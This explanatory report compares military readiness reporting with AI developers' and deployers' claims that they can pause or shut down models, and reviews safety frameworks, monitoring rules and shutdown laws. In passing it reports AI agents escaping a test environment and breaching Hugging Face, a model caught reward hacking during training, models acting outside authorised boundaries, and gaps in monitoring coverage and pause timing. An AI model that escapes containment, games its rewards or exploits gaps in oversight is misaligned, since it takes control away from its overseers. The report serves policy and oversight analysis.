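# Why reported readiness to shut down AI systems drifts from actual capability

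## What readiness and shutdown mean

Readiness is the ability to carry out a task when the need arises. The term is mostly military. The United States Department of Defense (also called the Department of War) defines it as the capacity of its forces to fight and to meet the demands of their assigned missions. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* still gave this definition in September 2026. Most units spend most of their time not fighting, so their superiors cannot tell by watching whether they could fight, and rely on commanders' reports instead.

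Companies that work with AI make similar reports. A developer, the company that trains a model, may state that it can pause the model or shut it down if something goes wrong. A deployer, an organisation that runs a product on a model (often one that another company trained), may state the same about its product. Companies rarely have occasion to do either, though the forced stops of 2026 tested some of these statements. Most of the time, outsiders have only the statement to go on.

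A readiness report is an organisation's own statement that it can carry out a task if called on. Demonstrated capability is what the organisation did when it carried out the task, in a test or for real. The readiness gap is the difference between the two.

### How American military units report readiness

American military units long reported their readiness through the Status of Resources and Training System, or SORTS, which mainly measured how many people and how much equipment and training a unit had. Auditors complained that this left out what units could do. In the defence act for fiscal year 1999, Congress ordered a new system that would measure capability in an "objective, accurate, and timely manner", and in 2002 the Department of Defense set up the Defense Readiness Reporting System, or DRRS. *Military Readiness* (2009), a Government Accountability Office audit for the Senate, found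 the two systems still running side by side, with Air Force units reporting in both. DRRS is now the only official system. It kept the resource ratings from SORTS and added a separate rating of whether a unit can do its mission.

The resource rating is the C-level. GAO's *Military Readiness* (2021) explains that a unit's commander reports at least once a month on four areas: personnel, equipment on hand, the condition of that equipment, and training. Each area gets a number from 1 (best) to 4, and the unit's overall C-level is normally the worst of the four. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Force Readiness Reporting* (2011), the instruction that defines the ratings, sets percentage bands for each area. To get the top personnel rating, a unit needs 90 per cent of its people and at least 85 per cent of those in critical specialties. For training, the top band starts at 85 per cent of essential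 tasks trained to standard, the second at 70 and the third at 55.

An invented battalion has 600 posts. It has filled 546 of them, or 91 per cent, which would earn a 1, but it has only 38 of its 50 critical specialists, or 76 per cent, which earns a 2. The lower figure counts, so personnel is a 2. Its equipment is nearly complete and in good order, which earns a 1 in both areas. It has trained 60 per cent of its essential tasks to standard, which earns a 3. The battalion is therefore C-3, so it can undertake many but not all portions of its wartime missions and would need significant help to make up for its shortages. A C-1 unit can undertake its full wartime mission, and a C-2 unit can undertake most of it. A C-4 unit needs more resources or training before it can undertake its missions, although its superiors may still send it to do part of them. C-5 is for units that are out of action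 on orders from above, for example while they switch aircraft types.

These measures are coarse. A unit with 90 per cent of its people gets the same personnel rating as a unit with all of them, as GAO pointed out in 2009. They also measure inputs, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff state in the instruction itself that a C-level alone does not predict how well a unit will fight. Most of the inputs are easy to count. Training is the exception, and its rating depends most on the commander's professional judgment, according to *The Fundamentals of Military Readiness* (Herrera, 2020), a guide for members of Congress.

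The mission rating is based on a unit's list of mission-essential tasks. Each task has conditions (terrain, weather, the kind of enemy) and standards that define success. The commander rates every task "yes", "qualified yes" or "no", then rates the mission as a whole. If more than half the tasks are "yes" and the rest are "qualified yes", the mission should be rated "yes". This rating is much closer to what a general or a minister wants to know, but it also leaves more room for opinion. GAO judged the mission ratings less objective and less precise than the older resource ratings, and cited a commander who rated a mission "qualified" although most of the tasks officially indispensable to it were rated "no".

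How closely a "yes" reflects actual performance depends on which rules the unit follows. Under the 2011 joint instruction, a "yes" on a task should reflect demonstrated performance in training or operations. The U.S. Air Force's *Force Readiness Reporting* (2024) has two entries for each performance measure. The "observed value" records what evaluators saw the unit do in an exercise or inspection. The "assessed value" is what the commander believes the unit could do, and it doesn't require an evaluated event. DRRS marks a measure as achieved or not based only on the assessed value. Commanders should still take recent performance into account and have the measures observed from time to time. But a "yes" can rest only on a commander's experience, and a reader who sees only the rating cannot tell when it does.

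Commanders can also change the calculated rating. Under the 2011 instruction they could not alter the ratings of the four resource areas, but they could raise or lower the overall C-level if they gave the reason in a written remark. GAO found that such changes made up less than a tenth of all assessments in the Army. Even so, the defence act for fiscal year 2020 directed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs to prohibit commanders from subjectively upgrading a C-level, and the Joint Staff implemented this through a waiver system from June 2020. A commander who wants to change the rating in either direction now needs the approval of a general in the chain of command, although a commander who is already a general can upgrade without approval. The reports that go to Congress under *10 U.S.C. § 482* must summarise each upgrade or downgrade, with the commander's reason.

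The U.S. Marine Corps' *Guidance on the Subjective Overrides of Overall Readiness Rating (C-Level)* (2020) lists acceptable reasons for overriding a unit's calculated rating. A unit should not get an override on the grounds that it expects to improve after next week's exercise, or that it would be ready if another battalion lent it a company. A unit with newer equipment than its official list may get one, because the calculation treats the listed items as missing. Raising the rating in that case makes the report more accurate, so an adjusted rating does not by itself show that anyone has embellished it.

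The new restriction covers only the C-level, which counts resources. Mission ratings still depend largely on one officer's judgment. The U.S. Air Force names the unit commander as the ultimate authority on them, and a commander may rate a mission above "no" even when one of its tasks is rated "no", provided that a remark explains how the unit would manage. Herrera notes that an Army commander who reports both C-4 and "yes" must likewise explain why the shortage does not matter.

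### What stopping an AI system involves

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers called weights. To use the model, someone loads a copy of the weights onto computers and sends it requests. Many copies can run at once, in different buildings and under different owners, and each keeps running when another stops. During training, the developer also saves copies of the weights at successive stages, called checkpoints, and anyone with access to a checkpoint and enough computing power can run it separately, so no single switch controls every copy and checkpoint.

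In ordinary speech, "stopping" a model can mean several things. The mildest is slowing it down, by limiting how many requests each customer can send or by running it on fewer machines. The model then answers fewer questions per hour but can still do everything it could before.

Cutting off customers means refusing requests from some or all outside accounts. This looks like a shutdown to the public, but staff and agents inside the company may still be using the model as much as before. Agents are programs that let a model take a series of actions by itself, such as writing and running code. Cutting off customers does not limit what the model can do on the developer's own network.

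A pause is a temporary halt to training, testing or use, with the intention of deciding later whether to resume. When a developer pauses training, it stops the computation that changes the weights and saves a checkpoint to continue from. Finished models stay in service during the pause, and the checkpoint can be used too.

Shutdown, in the strict sense, means stopping every running copy of a model, including those used internally, and keeping the model off until someone restarts it. The weights remain on disk, so a shutdown is reversible. The software that manages large data centres commonly restarts any program that stops, so engineers have to change that software's instructions as well as kill the running programs, and then check that nothing has restarted.

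Taking one of these actions doesn't always involve taking the others. A developer can pause training while still serving every customer, or stop serving customers while training continues. A company that promises to "stop" a model has therefore committed to very little unless it specifies which action it means.

Who is able to act depends on where the model runs.

| Where the model runs | Slowing it | Cutting off customers | Pausing training | Full shutdown |
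|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own machines | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| A cloud partner's service | Cloud partner | Cloud partner, for accounts it manages | Developer, for its own training | Cloud partner for the copies it runs, developer for the rest |
| A deployer's product, with the model at the developer | Deployer for its product, developer for the requests it accepts | Deployer for its users, developer for the deployer | Developer | Developer; the deployer can end only its own product |
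| Downloaded weights | Each holder of a copy | Each holder | Developer for its own training, each holder for any further training | Every holder, separately |

A developer can use a cloud company in two ways. It can rent computers and run its own software on them, in which case both the developer and the cloud company can stop the programs. Or, as in the table, the cloud company can sell access to the model through its own service. The cloud company then controls the customers' accounts and the running copies, so the developer has to ask for a shutdown unless the contract gives the developer direct control. How fast the shutdown happens depends on the contract and on who handles the request at the cloud company.

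The deployer and the developer of an AI product each control only part of its shutdown. Suppose a shop runs a customer-service agent on a developer's model. The shop can switch off its agent, but the model keeps running for everyone else. The developer can refuse the shop's requests, but the shop's software may then switch automatically to a rival's model and keep the agent running. Neither step cancels what the agent has already started, such as a queued refund or a job scheduled for midnight.

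Downloaded weights are the hardest case. The developer can take down the download page and stop supplying new versions, but it has no technical means of reaching copies that people have already downloaded. Those people may be in any country, and usually nobody has a complete list of them. A developer that has published a model's weights can therefore truthfully report only that it can stop running its own copies, not that it can shut the model down.

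The shutdown path is the whole chain from noticing a problem, through deciding and acting, to confirming that nothing is still running. The military distinction between resources and missions applies to it fairly directly. A company that lists a written procedure, an engineer on call and a tested stop command has counted its resources, which is something like reporting a C-level. The equivalent of a mission rating would need a task with conditions and a standard. For instance, the task might be to end all running of a named model, including internal use, within an hour on a Sunday night with the most experienced engineer out of reach, and to confirm it. An outsider who reads "we can shut the model down" should ask whether the company is describing its resources or its ability to perform such a task. If it is claiming the ability, the outsider should also ask whether anybody has watched the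 company do it.

### Where the readiness gap comes from

An organisation can fall short of its own readiness report in three ways, and a fire door is enough to show them all.

A hotel has a fire door on its third-floor landing, held open by a magnet. When the alarm sounds, the magnet releases the door, which should swing shut and latch to keep smoke off the stairs. In March the caretaker tests the alarm. The door swings shut but doesn't latch, so the caretaker leans on it until it clicks and writes "closes" in the log. The manager, who has forty doors to account for, then certifies to the insurer that all fire doors are fully operational, which is already untrue when the manager signs the certificate. This is inflation, the part of the gap between reported and actual readiness that arises when people write a report or pass it upward.

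In June, decorators lay a thicker carpet, and the door now drags and stops halfway. The certificate has become less accurate, although nobody has written anything false since March. This is decay, the part of the gap caused by changes in people, equipment or systems since the last test.

The remaining part comes from narrow testing, where the test covers less than the real task. The caretaker switched off the smoke-extraction fan before the March test because it was noisy. In a real fire, the fan starts with the alarm, and its draught is strong enough to hold the door open. Even if the door had latched by itself in March and the old carpet were still down, an honest caretaker would have passed a door that fails in a fire.

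The three causes call for different checks. Someone who compares the caretaker's log with the manager's certificate, and asks the caretaker what happened, can find the inflation without inspecting the door. Repeating the March test would reveal the carpet. The draught would show up only in a test with the fan running, no matter how often the hotel repeated the March test. A real fire would reveal the whole gap at once, but a guest who found the door open could not tell how much each cause contributed to the failure.

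Reported readiness can also understate actual capability. The Marine unit whose newer equipment counts as missing is more capable than its calculated rating, and a hotel with a nervous manager might list a sound door as faulty. For AI shutdown, overstating capability is the more worrying error, and a developer can easily make it without any dishonesty by testing too narrowly. A developer that rehearses only by cutting off its customers' access may succeed every time and still not know whether it can stop the agents running on its own network.

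## Pinning down what a shutdown claim covers

A claim such as "we can shut our model down at any time" commits a company to little until someone specifies what it covers. The answers to six questions would specify most of this: what the company would stop, where it runs, who may order the stop, how long the stop takes and when timing starts, when the company last did it, and who watched.

Suppose a developer makes this claim and a customer asks it the six questions. The revised claim might read: "Our on-call engineer can stop every copy on our own servers, without asking a manager, within 40 minutes of an alert. We last did it on a Tuesday morning in April, and our security team watched." This claim is much narrower than the original, but more useful. The customer can see that it leaves out the copies on a cloud partner's service, that no outsider has seen the stop work, and that the company's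 systems have been changing since April. The customer can also ask to see it done again.

An AI agent runs across several systems. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies arrange to halt dangerous machines, lists six places where someone can halt a running agent: the model, the agent's connections to tools and other services, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the processors underneath, and the power supply. Different firms usually control these places, and a halt at only one of them is incomplete. If the deployer cuts off a tool, the agent's program may try again or find another route. Cutting the power can corrupt logs that investigators would need later. A halt at any of the six places also doesn't recall emails the agent has sent or reverse payments it has made.

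The person authorized to order a shutdown may not be the person able to carry it out. At three in the morning, the engineer with the right passwords may need approval from a vice-president who is asleep. A company that has never rehearsed a shutdown can report only that it believes it could perform one, like an Air Force commander who enters an assessed value without an observed one.

### What the developers say

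Developers make most of their public promises about stopping in frontier safety frameworks, which list the dangerous capabilities a company looks for and what it will do if it finds them. Perez read the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, along with Microsoft's more general standard for responsible AI. None of the four documents requires the company to build a way to stop a running model. The three frontier frameworks deal mainly with whether to develop or release a model.

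In the April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's framework, the only response to a risk that the company judges unacceptable is to withhold the model from release. Perez found nothing in it for a model already in use. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, also could not identify a body inside Google DeepMind able to halt a deployment independently of the company's executives when it graded AI companies in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

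Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contains conditional promises to delay development and deployment, but it too does not cover models that are already running. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, commits the company to "halt further development" of a model that reaches the highest capability level, Critical, until the company has specified strong enough safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI announced it could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached that level in cybersecurity. It paused the internal work on Astra that fell short of stricter security controls and moved the model into isolated test environments, where development continued. OpenAI had not concluded that Astra had reached Critical, so it may not have broken its promise, but anyone who took "halt" to mean that all work would stop would have been wrong.

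METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, includes Meta and xAI among the twelve companies with published policies in its comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The Future of Life Institute credits Meta's framework for giving more detail on how the company identifies risks and models threats. That detail helps a reader understand what might go wrong at Meta, but not how the company would stop it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the frameworks of twelve developers and found many commitments too vague for anyone to tell whether the company had kept them. A developer that copied the best practice of every competitor would have scored 54 per cent, three times the median.

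All five companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 (Google signed for Google DeepMind). The accord recommends internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee. Perez found nothing in it about halting an AI system. An outside auditor could in principle ask to see a shutdown, but the companies have not promised to show one.

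### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI was much more specific about one part of its operations in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026). It issued this statement after its agents escaped a test environment in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The rule starts with automatic monitoring. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token it produces, roughly a piece of a word, and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after this system finds concerning activity. If the system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They then have 30 minutes to show that the alert is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

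Suppose an agent begins probing a forbidden server at 2.00 in the morning, and the monitoring system surfaces this at 2.10. If OpenAI meets its goal, the page goes out by 2.40. The teams look at the evidence and cannot agree, so at 3.10 they should pause the run. By then the agent has had 70 minutes. The process would be half an hour shorter if the alert went out immediately, and a team that recognises the danger at 2.45 can act at once. But the process could also take longer, because the half-hour for sending the page is a goal, and OpenAI sets no limit on the time before the activity surfaces or the time needed to carry out the pause and confirm it. It is also unclear whether activity counts as "surfaced" when a detector first flags it or only when the automated investigators have finished with it.

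The rule's one real strength is that the people who want to continue a run must prove that nothing is wrong, and a team still undecided after half an hour should pause. In many organisations, the burden of proof falls on the engineer who wants to stop an expensive run. Defaulting to a pause matters most at night, when the people on call may not feel entitled to interrupt someone else's experiment.

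The monitoring requirement covers reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and evaluations in which a model uses tools, for every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's leading models that summer. For Astra, it also covers all other tool use. It does not cover weaker models or runs without tools. OpenAI separately monitored its internal coding agents, but did not say that the 30-minute rule applied to those alerts. The company estimates that monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored. That is a lot of computing power on a busy cluster, so it is worth checking periodically whether the coverage has changed.

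A week later, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it, but it did not publish the rules. It also reported that its new monitors, when run on records of the July incident, would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is useful evidence about noticing a problem, but nobody had to wake up, read the alert and stop anything, so the two half-hours remain untested. Neither statement reports a timed rehearsal.

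The rule is therefore a claim that OpenAI's staff will pause a particular activity in its research environments within about an hour of a serious warning. Pausing one run is far from a shutdown in the strict sense. OpenAI describes "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues" as its end goal, which is not a claim that those procedures are ready.

### The letters to Congress

OpenAI repeated that goal in a letter to two Democratic members of the House of Representatives, Greg Casar and Doris Matsui. The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) dates the letter 2 September, but that is the date of Casar's reply, which dates the letter 31 August. The article explains that people still made the shutdown decision, but a reader who saw only the headline could easily have thought OpenAI was closer to an automatic shutdown than it was.

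On 10 August, Casar led dozens of members of Congress in asking for information. In a later reply to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, Casar (2026) wrote that the company had failed to release the logs and had left important questions open. Several of these questions bear directly on the 30-minute rule. Casar wanted to know how often OpenAI's models had gained unauthorised access to the internet from training or evaluation environments, and how often in the past year a model in internal use had acted outside its authorised boundary. Without those counts, an outsider cannot tell what share of such events the monitoring catches. Casar also asked about reports, which OpenAI had neither confirmed nor denied, that someone had disconnected monitoring systems during earlier tests; the 30-minute period does not begin if the monitoring is off.

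OpenAI had published a technical report and pointed Casar to it. It had also let two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine part of the record after the incident. Casar objected that the investigators had only six days of supervised access, did not see all of the models' output, and could study only the period from 26 June to 13 July. By Casar's account, the agents had first crossed the company's internet boundary on 26 May, a month before that period began.

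Rep. Greg Casar makes a similar complaint about Anthropic in *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026), writing that the company withheld its logs and failed to fully answer most of the questions. The missing answers, he says, include how many times in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its container, and which of Anthropic's internal systems a compromised model could reach. Anyone planning a shutdown needs the second answer, because somebody would have to check those systems before declaring the model stopped.

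### What deployers can stop

A deployer's claim usually concerns its own agent. "We can switch the agent off" may mean the company can close the chat window, stop the agent's program, or withdraw the passwords and permissions through which the agent reaches the company's email, payments and databases. Withdrawing permissions often matters most, since a stray copy of the program can do little without them. When different departments granted the permissions at different times, their withdrawal also takes the longest to check. A deployer that answers the six questions properly will have a list of these permissions.

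Past incidents give some idea of how often anyone stops a harmful system. Perez had two language models from different laboratories classify some 1,400 reported incidents of harm from AI, and kept 1,213. In 972 of those, or 80 per cent, nobody stopped the system. A stop was available but unused in 340 of these cases. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but either the technology or the legal authority for it was missing.

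For most kinds of AI, the authority to stop the system was missing. But in 30 of the 35 cases where an agent or other autonomous system had no available stop, the technical means were missing. Fifteen of those 30 cases involved vehicles, eight involved robots and only six involved software agents, so they are weak evidence about office software. The database also consists of reported harms, so it will seldom include a company that quietly stopped an agent in time. And the two language models agreed less often on how autonomous a system was than on what had stopped it. Even so, a deployer whose agent can act by itself should not assume that the product includes a working stop.

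Microsoft's 2022 Responsible AI Standard requires teams to describe how they would roll a system back and turn features off, and how long each step takes to reach all endpoints, meaning every place where the system runs. A feature that is off in one data centre may still be on in another, so a deployer that knows only when it sent the command does not know when the system stopped. But a team can describe a rollback without having tried one.

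The law can also assign the duty to stop a system to a company less able to stop it, as Perez points out. Under the EU AI Act, a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies one, takes over the provider's legal duties. The original provider must cooperate but no longer counts as the system's provider, even if it trained the model and still runs it. Before relying on the new provider's shutdown claim, a customer would want to know whom that company would call to stop the system and whether that person has agreed to answer.

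### Being able to stop and being willing to

Statements about pausing often mix a company's ability to stop with its willingness to do so. A company may have an excellent shutdown path and refuse to use it, for example because a competitor is about to release a better model. It may also promise sincerely to stop and then discover that it can't. A readiness report is about ability, so a test can support or refute it. The evidence for willingness to keep a pause commitment lies in the wording of the promise, what the company has done before, and what it would lose by pausing.

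Anthropic's case shows why they need separate treatment. In February 2026 the company dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. According to Perez, its policy in force from 8 July 2026 covers three scenarios, which differ in what competitors are doing, and commits Anthropic to "delay AI development and deployment as needed" in two of them. It makes no such commitment in the third, and "as needed" leaves room for judgment in the other two.

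None of this changed Anthropic's ability to stop anything. That same February, the company rolled back the training of a model called Mythos Preview because it had found reward hacking, in which a model earns its training rewards by cheating. In April it froze its reinforcement learning environments. It disclosed neither event until 31 August. Someone who had read only the policy would have seen that Anthropic was promising less than before and missed the evidence that it could interrupt its own training. That evidence covers only training, and rolling back a training run does not show that a company can stop a finished model that its staff use all day.

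OpenAI has also paused without a fixed promise to do so. In August 2026 it reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It decided when to begin and could decide when to resume. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* that twenty House Democrats asked Altman at the end of October to keep the pause until independent oversight existed. They could only ask, because nothing in the commitment gave outsiders a say.

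The Future of Life Institute sees "backsliding on pause commitments" at Google DeepMind and recommends that the company reverse it. This criticizes the company's willingness to pause. The missing answer about who could halt a deployment is relevant to both willingness and ability, because an executive who alone can order a stop may decline to do so or may be hard to reach.

### What the laws accept as proof

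Perez surveyed forty AI laws, standards and corporate frameworks and found binding requirements to stop something in only seven. Most of those apply to a service or a particular use of it. Only three, in the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, apply to a system while it is running. The rules and bills below are the ones a developer is most likely to cite or to have argued about.

| Rule | Status | What it asks for | What it accepts as proof |
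|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Voluntary | Delaying or withholding development or deployment | A published company policy |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | The capability for a prompt full shutdown | The capability, and written conditions for using it |
| California SB 53 | Law | Reports of critical safety incidents, but no power to stop a model | The company's own reports |
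| New York RAISE Act | Law; current version takes effect in January 2027 | The same on both points | The company's own reports |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Law | A stop function in high-risk systems | Technical documents and instructions for use |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Law | Restriction, withdrawal or recall of a general-purpose model if the Commission requires it | Compliance with the Commission's measure |
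| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill in the House of Representatives | A maintained capability to shut a system down | The capability; an audit follows only after an ordered stop |

Voluntary promises came first. Sixteen companies agreed at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety policies, and four more joined later, according to METR. A company could meet that part of the agreement by publishing a document.

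SB 1047, a California bill of the same year that the governor vetoed, would have gone further by requiring developers to be able "to promptly enact a full shutdown" of the training run, the model and every derivative under their control. This is close to shutdown in the strict sense. The bill extended the requirement to operators of large computing clusters. Developers would also have had to write down in advance when they would use the capability, and to consider whether a sudden stop might disrupt critical infrastructure.

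California's later law, SB 53, has no such requirement. Developers must report critical safety incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but the law gives nobody the power to interrupt the model. New York's RAISE Act uses the same wording. SB 53 may still have some force by holding companies to what they have published. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including one for loss of control. If the group is right about the law, a voluntary statement can become an obligation. This would make company statements more reliable, but it would also give companies a reason to promise less. OpenAI's *pacing our model development* calls for SB 53 to also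 require monitoring for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. This would help developers notice a problem, which is the first step toward a shutdown.

The closest thing to a compulsory stop in American AI law is a rule about labelling. Under the California AI Transparency Act, a provider must revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer has altered a system so that it can no longer mark its output as AI-made. The customer must then stop using the system, but the system keeps running for everyone else. When the federal government wanted to restrict two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, it relied on export controls because it had no law on stopping AI.

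Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that a human overseer be able to halt a high-risk system in a safe state "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The provider must assess the oversight measures in its technical documents before the system goes on sale and explain them in the instructions for use. Perez notes that the Act does not define a safe state, gives no public authority power over the button, and never requires anyone to confirm that a system has stopped running. An inspector who finds the documents in order learns that the provider designed a button, but not whether it still works after a year of software updates.

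Article 93 gives the European Commission power over general-purpose models, the kind behind most chatbots and agents. The Commission can require a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. According to The Next Web, the Commission has had this power since 2 August 2026. The EU's AI Office publishes nothing that would show whether the Commission has used it. The power concerns a model's availability on the market, so a developer could withdraw a model from every European customer while its own staff went on using it. The article might not cover a model that never left the company. OpenAI says the main model in the July incident was internal and never on the market.

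Many of the large developers' European promises rest on a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed in full. Signatories commit to restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model if they themselves judge its systemic risks unacceptable.

South Korea and Vietnam have gone further on paper. In South Korea, the head of any central government agency can require a company to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people, and the company must comply unless it has good cause not to. Perez doubts that this would work in a real emergency, because no particular agency is responsible for ordering the shutdown. Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, requires developers and providers to respond to a serious incident by fixing, suspending or recalling the system, and lets government agencies order a suspension.

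### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is the American bill that bears most directly on shutdown claims. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it as H.R. 9917 on 23 July. It went to a House subcommittee on cybersecurity and had not become law by 4 October, when Perez completed the survey.

The bill would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to make rules requiring these companies to "maintain a technical capability" to stop the model from answering requests, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The bill does not define "shut down", so it is unclear whether a company would have to stop internal copies that nobody outside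 the company can use.

In the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), the sponsors complain that no law obliges developers to maintain "a functioning ability to intervene". Their bill would require companies to have this ability, but not to demonstrate that it works. It sets no time limit and requires no drill or certificate from an outside tester. Standards for carrying out a shutdown would be voluntary.

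After certain serious incidents, the Secretary could order a company to act. The company would have to do so "as soon as practicable", preserve the model's weights and operating records, and confirm that it had carried out the order. The Secretary would then have to verify this by audit, operating data, on-site inspection or other forensic review. This is stronger than anything in the European or Californian rules, because someone outside the company would have to establish that the system had stopped. But if a company had never rehearsed a shutdown, the first outside check of its shutdown path would come during an emergency.

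The Secretary could look earlier. The bill would let the department investigate and demand documents and testimony, and a motivated official might use those powers to request test records. The annual rules might also specify what it takes to maintain a capability. The bill does not require the department to do either.

The bill's definitions also may not cover one of the events that its sponsors cite in its favour, the attack on Hugging Face by AI agents. An emergency order requires a "covered incident", which the bill limits to events outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents were taking part in an evaluation. The government could argue that the test ended when the agents left the test environment, but the company could reply that the bill covers only systems made available to third parties and that the main model involved was for internal use.

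Companies that broke the rules could face penalties of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for disobeying an order. Technical defects do not count as violations if the company corrects them within 30 days of discovery. This is reasonable towards a company that tests its shutdown path and repairs the faults it finds. But the 30 days begin only when someone discovers the fault, and a company that never tests is unlikely to discover one.

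## Checking a readiness report for inflation

A claim can be specific about what it covers and still be untrue when someone signs it. American auditors have been finding such errors in military reports for more than forty years. The Pentagon's inspector general counted at least 41 reports from 1984 to 1996 that dealt at least partly with how well SORTS or its predecessor worked. GAO noted in 1998 that the great majority described lasting faults. Some of the people responsible for inflated reports were lying, but many others followed the rules as they understood them and still produced reports that were too favourable.

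### More requirements than days

Readiness reports can become inflated when the required work takes more time than is available. *Lying to Ourselves* (Wong and Gerras, 2015) cites a 2002 study by Wong at the U.S. Army War College, which added up all the training that headquarters required of company commanders, who typically lead a hundred or so soldiers. The total was 297 days, but the commanders had only 256 available. A commander who used every available day could complete about 86 per cent of the training, so a company that reported 100 per cent must have combined some of it, cut it short or skipped it. In 2012, Army inspectors visited 16 locations to see how companies coped with the cycle of preparing for deployment. The companies could not finish all the mandatory training and paperwork at any of them.

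The commander still has to report on every requirement. One officer told Wong and Gerras that a commander who truthfully reports 85 per cent looks like the only one in the Army who failed, because all the others report full completion. So the commander does the most important training properly, rushes the rest and reports all of it as complete. Headquarters sees 100 per cent for every requirement and has no reason to think the load is too heavy. It can add another course the next year, which makes honest reporting even harder.

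Officers gave examples of this. In one nine-man squad, the brightest soldier took an online course nine times so that everybody would have a certificate. A company in a war zone radioed its platoons, told them not to touch girls, and counted this as the quarter's training on preventing sexual assault. These are failures of paperwork, although the second could have serious consequences. Another captain misreported readiness itself, recording 90 per cent of the unit's vehicles as ready for months while believing that they would all break down if ordered to move.

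Wong and Gerras, both retired Army officers, held discussions with scores of officers and some civilians. They met captains at two Army bases, majors at a third, staff officers at the Pentagon, and former battalion and brigade commanders at the War College. Officers tended to begin by denying that they misrepresented the truth. After about 20 minutes they would start to hint otherwise, and once they had conceded that they sometimes did, they talked more freely.

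This is a good way to learn how people inflate reports and how they justify it to themselves. It can't show how often they do it, because the two researchers don't say how many people took part or how many admitted to it, and they chose which remarks to quote. Most of their examples are also about training certificates and other administration, and few are about C-levels. This evidence is too narrow to support their conclusion that Army officers lie in the routine performance of their duties. The complaint does date back to at least 1970, when a War College study they cite found inaccurate reporting "rampant" at every rank it sampled, from first lieutenant to brigadier general.

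The officers inflated only some reports. They said that calls to evacuate casualties were prompt and accurate, because everyone knew who would act on them and why. They took much less care over reports that seemed to disappear into a headquarters. One officer made sure the figures were right for a commander who was going to use them, but accepted "a margin of error" in figures for the staff. A reader who wants accurate reports should make it obvious what they are for.

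But people disagree about which reports matter. Some officers thought it acceptable not to report a soldier who had fired a weapon by accident, while others considered the discharge a serious breach that a leader must report. One senior officer said troops did not report some contacts with the enemy because each one required a PowerPoint write-up they thought useless.

The people who receive the figures often know they are wrong. Pentagon staff officers told Wong and Gerras that nobody believed the compliance data, and one cheerfully admitted to submitting inaccurate data in an earlier assignment. Insiders can allow for this, but when the same figures go into an answer to Congress, readers there don't know how much to discount them.

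### Why commanders avoid bad news

A commander with plenty of time may still not want to report a decline. Military leaders told GAO, for its 1997 testimony to Congress, that some commanders saw their SORTS reports as scorecards that could affect their promotion. The leaders also attributed the reluctance to a "can do" spirit. Both explanations are second-hand, because the leaders were describing other commanders, but they fit what officers later told Wong and Gerras about competition for promotion in a shrinking Army.

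The incentive can also push a rating down. American units in Iraq and Afghanistan rated the readiness of the local forces they worked with. A colonel told Wong and Gerras that these ratings fell to red when a new American commander arrived and rose to green as that commander prepared to leave. A low first rating doesn't hurt the new commander, because the blame falls on the predecessor, and it leaves room for improvement. Someone with only one commander's reports would see steady progress, and would need the reports from before and after to notice that the same force had been rated as improving several times.

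In the 1990s, GAO repeatedly found that SORTS ratings were more favorable than what people in the field told its auditors. Staff at major commands were gravely concerned about the strain of frequent deployments, yet fewer than a third of the frequently deployed units that the auditors reviewed had dropped below their planned readiness levels. Army commanders estimated that a unit needed three to six months to recover full combat effectiveness after a peacekeeping operation, but the ratings of returning units hardly changed. GAO would not say conclusively that these units should have reported lower readiness. Commanders who complain to auditors may be worried about the next year, while the ratings cover only current readiness.

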